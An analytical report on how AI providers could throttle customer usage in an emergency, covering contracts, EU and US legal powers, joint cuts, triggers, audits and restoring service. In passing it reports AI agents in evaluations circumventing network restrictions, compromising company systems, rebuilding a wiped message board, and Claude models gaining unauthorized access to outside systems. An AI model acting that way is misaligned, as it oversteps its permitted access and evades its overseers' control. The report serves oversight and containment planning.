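Reserved capacity comes with firmer promises. OpenAI describes its Reserved Tier as available "even during periods of peak demand", and an emergency cut would take that availability away.

OpenAI can't easily remove that promise by editing its website. If its documents conflict, the customer's order form takes precedence over the general agreement. Changes to the agreement don't apply to order forms that both sides signed before OpenAI announced them, except for changes OpenAI makes to comply with the law. A provider that wants the right to cut reserved capacity in an emergency should therefore negotiate it before the customer signs.

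A suitable clause would let the provider reduce a customer's reservation for a limited time, whether or not the customer was at fault, in return for a proportional refund. Large customers would probably want a guaranteed minimum capacity and a phone call from a named person, which are reasonable demands that a provider could plan for.

Speed guarantees are less of an obstacle to throttling OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI does not guarantee its response times in Fast mode. For GPT-5.6 and earlier models, some large customers have agreements under which OpenAI may give them credits when responses are too slow.

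AWS is better protected because its *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* excludes downtime caused by suspending a customer in accordance with the contract, so a suspended customer gets no credit. It is less clear whether the exclusion would cover a customer whose quota AWS lowered without suspending it. AWS couldn't settle the question by changing the guarantee immediately, because it promises 90 days' notice of changes that weaken a guarantee.

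AWS's customer agreement provides for emergencies in one place. AWS normally gives 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important function, but it can give less to "address an emergency" or comply with the law, as long as it gives customers as much notice as is practicable. This exception would help AWS remove a model from Bedrock, though AWS wrote it for discontinuing functions, not for reducing how much each customer may use them.

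Microsoft could afford the penalties for downtime. According to *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans*, a guide by the consultancy Redress Compliance, Microsoft credits customers 10 percent of the month's Azure OpenAI charge if uptime falls below 99.9 percent, and 25 percent if it falls below 99 percent. Six hours of downtime in a 30-day month would leave uptime at 99.2 percent, so a customer with a $1 million monthly bill would get a $100,000 credit. The credit would rise to $250,000 if the outage lasted more than 7.2 hours.

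Even those credits might not apply to throttling. Redress Compliance says the uptime guarantee measures only whether the service answered. If a 429 error counts as an answer, Microsoft could refuse nine requests in ten without owing anything.

### Why a provider might wait for an order

A provider would have better legal protection if it cut service under a government order than if it did so on its own judgment. OpenAI isn't liable for failures caused by "governmental action" beyond its reasonable control, and AWS has a similar exemption for government orders. A voluntary cut is within the provider's control, so it isn't clear that either exemption would cover it. Anthropic can suspend a customer, or end the contract immediately, if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing the service.

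This gives providers an incentive to delay cutting reserved capacity, even in an emergency. A provider that sees agents multiplying at 2 a.m. may have the right to lower its standard limits at once, but its lawyers might prefer to wait for an official order before touching reserved capacity. Contracts that expressly allowed voluntary emergency cuts would remove much of this incentive.

Contracts differ on whether an informal government request is enough to justify a cut. AWS may end a customer's contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so it doesn't need a binding order. OpenAI may limit a customer's access on legal grounds only when the law requires it, so it would have a weaker case for cutting reserved capacity if an official had merely asked than if the official had signed an order.

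Customers who use Claude through a cloud host would have little ground to object if Anthropic asked for the cut. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for the hosts' platforms and warn that changes to them may materially affect a customer's use of Claude. AWS may end a customer's contract immediately if a technology partner requires AWS to change how it provides that partner's software. AWS's separate agreement with Anthropic would determine whether AWS had to comply with such a request.

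Anthropic may designate certain models as "Covered Models" and then keep and review what customers send and receive, even on a cloud platform. It could therefore identify suspicious use of those models in Bedrock, but it would still need AWS to lower a customer's quota.

### Who decides inside the company

Developers publish safety frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in mid-2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately. The policy's examples were blocking some of the model's responses, switching to a less capable model for certain subjects, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If such measures weren't enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a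 weaker one.

Those examples didn't include rate limits. That makes sense for a policy concerned mainly with what a model can do, but lower limits would be an obvious addition for dangers that grow with the number of agents.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave final decisions to the chief executive or a designee, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board could reverse those decisions. Such arrangements suit decisions about releasing a model, which take weeks. For a cut needed within minutes, executives would need to authorize on-call staff in advance, for example to halve rate limits for two hours while they found someone more senior.

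### Powers in Europe and the states

The European Commission has the clearest written power over models already on sale. Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has let it ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

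The power applies to a particular model from a particular provider. "Restrict" might be broad enough to cover a temporary usage cap, and a cap could also count as a measure to reduce risk, but the article doesn't mention caps or rate limits. To slow the whole market, the Commission would need to make a separate request to each provider.

The procedure is also slow for an emergency. The Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before acting, though it can skip this when the matter is urgent. It may also hold a structured dialogue first. In an emergency, officials could probably act within days, and a provider that agreed with them could lower its limits while they were drafting the request.

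California and New York require AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

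Neither law gives officials the power to order a cut in usage or the withdrawal of a model after an incident. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. A developer that included emergency throttling in its framework would therefore have a legal reason to carry it out, but also a reason to keep the wording vague.

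### What US federal law permits

Export control is the fastest federal power used so far. The June directive took effect immediately. It was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

An export order can also affect companies other than the developer. Greenberg Traurig warned that customers might need their own controls if their internal tools or agents passed foreign employees' requests to a restricted model. It advised them to look for indirect connections, including vendors that might keep sending requests to a suspended model. Such checks could help close routes to the model that the developer doesn't control, but a large company would need days or weeks to find them all.

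The June order set no limit on usage. The Commerce Department could perhaps attach a token limit to an export license, but export controls depend on foreign access, so they would be an awkward way to slow all AI activity. They offer no obvious basis for limiting an American citizen who uses an American model at home.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a similar gap. It lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president could use it quickly against foreign customers, but it would be poorly suited to a domestic agent that had escaped its owner's control.

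President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI is mainly about models that aren't yet public. It set up a framework that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before release, O'Brien reported. Participation is voluntary, and the government hadn't finished developing the framework by late June. The order therefore offers little help with a model that is already running, and a 30-day review is far too slow for an incident that spreads in hours.

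### GPT-5.6 Sol and approval by request

The government soon influenced a release without a formal ban. Sam Altman spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24. Two days later, OpenAI announced a limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI did not name the customers.

OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model didn't cross the company's risk threshold. But it acknowledged that combining Sol with other tools could create unforeseen risks, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. It expected to make Sol more widely available within weeks. OpenAI also objected to government approval of customers, writing that it shouldn't become "the long-term default".

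A list of approved customers is easy to enforce in an emergency, and fast if the provider cooperates. But it controls access to one model and doesn't limit how much each approved customer uses it. Twenty customers with limits of 40 million tokens a minute each could still use 800 million a minute together.

Approval by request also leaves excluded customers with little protection. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, with no law, process or oversight. Her objection is a strong reason not to make the practice routine. In an emergency lasting a few hours, a quick request may be better than waiting for a hearing, but the request should expire automatically and officials should have to explain it afterward.

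### Powers proposed in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier developers that would go much further than voluntary vetting. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

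These powers would mostly cover training and the use of models inside the laboratories, which customer rate limits miss. They would be useful before a dangerous model existed or while a developer was using one to build its successor. They wouldn't let officials halve customers' usage the same day. A law meant to support emergency throttling would need to specify who could order a cut, how deep it could be and when it would end.

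David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The concern is reasonable, because evaluators and waiting periods cost a small developer proportionally more, and a leading laboratory may help write tests that suit its own methods. But Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic's own training and delay its use of new models, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the plan.

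An emergency power over usage would carry a different risk of capture. If every provider had to make the same percentage cut, the largest providers would lose the most revenue, so they would have little to gain from an unnecessary order. If officials could choose which provider to cut, competitors would have a reason to lobby for the order, because they could pick up that provider's customers the same day.

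## What would several providers need in order to cut limits together?

If one provider lowers its limits alone, customers can send some of the refused work to its rivals. A joint cut would reduce that problem, but the providers would first have to agree on what would trigger it, how to measure it, which customers to exempt and how to check that everyone complied. Researchers have written a fair amount about AI emergencies since 2023, but not much of it concerns throttling, and even less concerns competitors throttling at the same time.

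### What the emergency proposals say about throttling

*Deployment Corrections* is an early statement of the idea and still one of the most specific. It lists four kinds of access frequency limit, which cap the prompts users send, the calls a model makes to other software, the number of people who use a model, and the number of applications built on it. Today's rate limits resemble only the first. A cap on calls to other software might suit agents better, since it would restrict their actions as well as the amount of text they process.

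In one of its hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour start working well. Some of them then help destabilize a small country's government, and others hunt for trade secrets about computer chips. The company can't tell who is behind the second group. It restores a lower limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it approved beforehand, such as emergency services, and informs government agencies and industry partners. The limit stays for several months while the company tracks down the culprits. Nobody asks other developers to lower their limits, so the culprits could have moved to another model.

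In a 2025 study for the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend regular exercises and containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". Throttling fits that description, but the study's summary doesn't mention it.

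*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Providers planning a joint cut would need a shared scale of that kind. The paper, a revision of "Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk" (November 2025), concentrates on prevention and monitoring, the first two of the four stages into which Chinese law divides an emergency. Throttling belongs to the third stage, response, which comes before recovery.

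*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental losses of control from those in which an AI system works against its controllers. For accidents, such as agents competing for resources faster than people can follow, it recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. When a system works against its controllers, it recommends that officials authorize each step deliberately and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The paper mentions "rate limiters on autonomous decision-making" once, in a list of circuit breakers for a single organization, and doesn't explain how they would work. It also argues that a circuit breaker should leave systems disconnected if it breaks, whereas Google promised after its 2025 outage that its quota system would let requests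 through if it failed.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways to govern inference, including rate limiting, and finds that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology. This finding assumes a cooperative provider and a user of low to medium capability. A joint cut therefore looks feasible among willing companies, but it would be weak against a provider that only pretended to take part.

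### Exam hours in China

Chinese AI companies have restricted the same function at the same time for two years running. About 13.4 million students took the national university entrance exam, the gaokao, in June 2025. During exam hours on June 7 to 10, the country's most popular chatbots stopped answering questions about photos of test papers. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi turned off photo recognition. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognized photos but refused those showing exam questions. The restrictions also affected some university students, who weren't taking the exam, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025).

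In 2026 the companies announced the restriction more than a week ahead. They told state television that the platforms would stay open and that only exam-related features would close, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). Providers of online homework tools also took part.

On the first morning of the gaokao, 伍 and 霍, two journalists in Shenzhen, sent Doubao a picture of a practice paper from outside an exam site (*高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, 2026). On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the feature was closed and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, it replied only that the image didn't qualify and the upload had failed. Once the exam began, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same picture.

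It isn't clear who coordinated this. *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！* (张, 林 and 张, 2026), a commentary by three radio journalists, calls it an industry consensus. But *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) reports that two days before the exam, a department at Baidu said it hadn't yet received notice of any restrictions on its chatbot. This suggests that Baidu was expecting instructions.

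Restricting a feature during the exam is much easier than cutting limits in an emergency. Everyone knows the exam dates long in advance, so engineers can build and test the restriction in spring. The restriction covers one feature that few businesses depend on, and it ends at a fixed hour. Mistakes do little harm, because a student whose homework photo is refused can try again that evening. No company loses customers to a rival, since the rivals close the same feature. An emergency cut would come without warning, affect paying businesses and have no certain end.

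The instruction "Don't answer photos of exam questions" was also simple. It means nearly the same thing to every company, yet they carried it out in different ways. "Cut usage by half" is far more ambiguous.

### Why "half" means different things

Suppose a customer's agents process 500,000 input tokens a minute, 400,000 of them from the cache, and produce 20,000 output tokens. Suppose also that new input costs $10 per million tokens, cached input $1 and output $50. Providers differ in how they count this usage toward their limits.

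| Service | What counts | This customer's count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | new input, and output separately | 100,000 and 20,000 tokens a minute |
| OpenAI's API | estimated tokens, including cached input | about 500,000 tokens a minute |
| Gemini API | spending, among other limits | $24 per ten minutes |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | a weighted total, with no fixed limit for Gemini | 240,000 tokens a minute, if cached input counts a tenth and output counts five times |

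Suppose the customer is exactly at its limit on the first three services, and all three halve that limit. The customer could make its agents carry less of their history, which removes the 400,000 cached tokens but somewhat lowers quality. At OpenAI, its count falls to 100,000, below the new limit of 250,000, so it can keep producing as much output as before. On the Gemini API, its spending falls only from $24 to $20, still above the new limit of $12. At Anthropic, the change doesn't help, because the cached tokens never counted toward the limit.

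On Agent Platform, halving the customer's threshold might not reduce usage at all, and on the other services the cut wouldn't affect customers far below their limits. Four providers could therefore each report halving their limits while total usage barely changed.

### A common measure based on recent use

The providers could avoid most of this by temporarily capping each customer at a share of its recent use rather than a share of its limit. Under an order to cut by half, each provider would cap a customer at half of what that customer usually uses there. The providers wouldn't have to agree on a unit, because each would compare a customer's use only with that customer's own past use.

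Billing records are a good basis for *B*, since they already combine new input, cached input and output across all of a provider's models. If a customer uses *N* new input tokens, *C* cached ones and *O* output tokens a minute, at prices *p*ₙ, *p*꜀ and *p*ₒ, then

*B* = *p*ₙ*N* + *p*꜀*C* + *p*ₒ*O*,

added up over the models it uses. The customer in the example has a *B* of $2.40 a minute. The providers should freeze the prices in the formula, or else a price cut in the middle of the emergency would loosen the cap. They should also count work that runs on reserved capacity as if the customer had paid the ordinary price.

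Under a spending cap alone, a customer could switch from an expensive model to a cheap one and run many more agents for the same money. Capping output tokens at the same share of recent use would mostly prevent this.

The choice of period also matters. The provider could use the customer's median use in the same hour of the week over the last four weeks. Suppose a customer used $2.20, $2.40, $2.40 and $9.00 a minute on four Tuesday mornings, with the last figure high because someone had hijacked its account. The average is $4.00, but the median is still $2.40. Using the same hour also prevents a company that is quiet at night from starting the morning with a limit near zero.

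When several providers use this measure, it also keeps customers from moving refused work from one provider to another. Suppose the customer has a standby account at a second provider, where it normally spends 20 cents a minute. If both providers cut to half of recent use, the caps are $1.20 and 10 cents a minute, so the standby account can't absorb the refused work. If both had halved their limits instead, the standby account would probably have had plenty of room. The providers don't need to tell each other who their customers are.

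New accounts have no past use, so the providers would have to agree on a starting allowance for them that is low enough to make opening hundreds of accounts not worth the trouble. That is hard on honest newcomers, but it seems acceptable for a cut lasting a few hours.

### An illustrative sequence

The sequence below is an illustration, not an existing plan. It begins with the steps that do the least damage if the alarm is false.

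| Step | Control that exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze tier upgrades and growth | automatic upgrade rules, Anthropic's and OpenAI's ramp limits, Microsoft's setting that turns off upgrades | a single switch for all customers, and a published growth limit at Google |
| 2. Pause batch work | separate batch queues with their own limits | a documented way to hold queued jobs without canceling them |
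| 3. Cap each customer at a share of recent use | limits for individual customers, and billing records | an agreed baseline, software to apply it to everyone, and contracts that allow cuts to reserved capacity |
| 4. Withdraw named models | the procedure that Anthropic and its hosts used in June 2026 | a faster way to reach the hosts, and substitutes arranged in advance |

The freeze should also cover purchases of reserved capacity, as well as the credits and saved resets that let subscribers continue past their caps. It would inconvenience few customers other than companies launching a product that day. Pausing batches delays work that customers have already agreed to wait for, though some may be counting on results by morning.

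The third step is the first that takes away capacity people are currently using. Providers could begin at 80 percent of recent use and go lower only if the trouble continued. Withdrawing models comes last because it breaks products outright. If the danger clearly lies in one model, though, the providers that sell it should start by withdrawing it, and the others may not need to do anything.

Microsoft follows a similar order in its AI incidents. Its security staff try to reduce active harm within the first hour, broaden the response over the next 24 hours, and then fix the cause. They list throttling access as one way to contain an incident before the investigation is finished. An hour is a long time when agents double their use every ten minutes, so at least the freeze should be automatic.

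### Triggers and false alarms

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that because people wrote the rule when they were calm, nobody has to make the decision in a panic. AI providers have no equally obvious number to watch. Their traffic jumps whenever a popular model comes out, and a few thousand dangerous agents could go unnoticed on an ordinary busy morning. A better signal might be many unrelated accounts whose usage suddenly grows at the same rate, together with reports from victims.

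Recognizing an emergency could easily take longer than cutting limits, and a fast throttle doesn't help much if the alarm comes late. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

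A more sensitive trigger would catch such things earlier but also go off by mistake more often. Suppose five providers each have one false alarm a year, at random times. If any single alarm starts a joint cut, the industry suffers five needless cuts a year. If a cut requires alarms at two providers within a day of each other, the expected number is

10 pairs × 2/365 ≈ 0.055 a year,

or about one needless cut every 18 years. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they wouldn't be if the providers used the same detection software. The stricter rule also misses agents that stay with one provider, and waiting for a second alarm costs time.

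A sensible compromise is to require more evidence for more severe steps. One provider's alarm could start the freeze everywhere for two hours. Two alarms could let named staff at each company pause batches and cap usage. A person should always decide whether to withdraw a model. *Deployment Corrections* also recommends a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for severe ones. Microsoft advises its responders that escalating unnecessarily does little harm. That applies to waking a colleague or starting a short freeze, but not to halving every bank's capacity.

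### How the providers would reach each other

The providers need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the affected systems. If agents had broken into one company's network, they could read its email or send messages in its name. A forged request to cut everyone's usage would itself be an effective attack. Staff could sign requests with keys exchanged beforehand and confirm them by phone with a person they know.

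The message can be short. It would name the step, when it starts and ends, and the baseline period, and describe the technical signs of the attack. It doesn't need to include customers' names or future prices. Even so, competitors that agree to sell less could break competition law, so providers would want guidance from regulators before any emergency.

*Deployment Corrections* suggests that providers could start coordinating through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, or through nonprofit centers like the ones banks use to warn each other about cyberattacks. One company's disclosure can help another find problems of its own. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access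 to real organizations' systems.

But warnings don't yet seem to be part of every company's plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic half marks for its incident procedures, partly because its policy didn't mention sharing information with outsiders during an incident.

### Hospitals and defenders

Some customers should keep their access, including hospitals, emergency services and the security teams fighting the agents. The providers would have to approve them in advance, because nobody can check thousands of applications during a crisis. Many hospitals use AI through a software vendor, so the provider sees only the vendor's account. The vendor could put hospital traffic in a separate project or workspace, and the provider could exempt only that traffic.

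Exempting customers also makes their accounts targets for attackers. In another hypothetical case in *Deployment Corrections*, a company decides not to exempt its approved customers because attackers might break into their accounts. A safer exemption would let a hospital continue at its usual level of use but not exceed it. Attackers who stole its key would then have to compete with the hospital for the same tokens, and the hospital would probably notice. Security teams are harder to accommodate because they may need several times their usual capacity. A provider could raise their caps individually, after a phone call.

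Exemptions mean deeper cuts for everyone else. If exempt customers account for 10 percent of use and the provider cuts everyone else's use by half, total use falls only to 55 percent. To halve total use, the provider would have to cut the others to about 44 percent of their normal use. Every large company will have a reason to seek an exemption, and a long list of exemptions would defeat the purpose of the cut.

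Exempt customers still need a fallback in case the provider withdraws the model itself. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. *Deployment Corrections* recommends writing such plans into contracts.

### Proof and practice

A provider that joined a cut but secretly kept serving its best customers would take business from its rivals, so the others will want proof that it complied. An outside auditor could keep ordinary-looking accounts at every provider, send steady traffic from them and record when the refusals begin. Willison's script did this for one model in June 2026. Such an audit would show when the cut took effect, but not whether it applied to every customer.

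An auditor needs the providers' records to check that they have cut limits for all their customers. If a provider had spared a tenth of its customers, an auditor who checked 30 at random would have about a 4 percent chance (0.9³⁰) of missing all the spared ones. A provider that spared only its two largest customers would almost certainly escape such a check, so the auditor should select customers with probability proportional to their use. The auditor should also check that the provider's own researchers aren't using the machines left idle by the cuts.

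The providers would also have to practice cutting limits together. Anthropic promises in its policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, to hold exercises for incidents that include restricting access in a safety emergency. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls current response practices fragmented and proposes exercises on scenarios such as model theft. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on whether they have held an emergency exercise involving AI since 2024. There seems to be no public account of several AI providers rehearsing a joint cut in customers' limits. Until they do, their ability to make one is unproven, as Rosenbacke and colleagues say of untested stops.

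In a modest first drill, staff at each company could get an unexpected call at 3 a.m., confirm that it was genuine and cut usage by 5 percent for ten minutes. The cut would affect only customers who had volunteered in return for credit. The auditor would time each company from the call to the first refused request. Chinese companies already get similar practice every June, but with only one feature.

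### Restoring service

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this. The company rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

Suppose a joint cut and the investigation remove 99 percent of the dangerous agents. If the rest double every ten minutes, they need log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings to regain their old numbers, which takes about 66 minutes. The providers could therefore raise caps in stages, perhaps from 50 percent of recent use to 70, 85 and then 100, and monitor usage for at least two hours after each increase. Agents could wait longer than that, so the providers should keep looking for weeks after the last increase.

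The providers would also have to restore their limits together. If one returned to full service while the others were still at 70 percent, the others' customers would send it their backlogged work, and those providers would be tempted to restore service early next time.

### Political abuse and rivals that stay out

A system that lets someone slow most of a country's AI use within minutes would tempt governments to misuse it. The exam restrictions had a reasonable aim, but they show that a country's main chatbots can all disable a function at the same time. A government could use the same arrangement to keep people from asking about a protest or an election.

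Some rules would make this harder. A cut should apply the same percentage to all customers who aren't exempt, whatever they write about, and the list of exemptions should be fixed beforehand. The cut should lapse after a few hours unless a named official renews it and publishes the reasons. That conflicts somewhat with Gruetzemacher's advice to hold each step until someone has verified that the threat is gone, since a cut could expire while hostile agents are still active. Requiring renewal is probably worth that risk, because an official with good evidence can renew a cut in minutes, and one without it will have to explain the renewal. These rules wouldn't restrain a government willing to ignore them. Such a government could already order providers to withdraw a model, but a rehearsed joint system would let it act faster and more easily.

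Providers also have reason to fear a rival that refuses to take part. Suppose the companies that handle 80 percent of all AI use join and halve their traffic, turning away 40 percent of the total. An outsider with the other 20 percent would have to triple its traffic to absorb that work, and few companies keep that many machines idle. If it could grow by a quarter, it would take on only 5 percent of the original total, and overall use would still fall by 35 percent.

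A holdout therefore doesn't ruin a joint cut that lasts only a few hours. Dangerous agents may still move there first, since their owners have the strongest motive to switch, and the holdout can keep some of the customers it gains. A cut lasting weeks would give it time to add machines and sign contracts. Providers that expect this will be reluctant to join an open-ended cut, which is another reason to keep joint cuts short.
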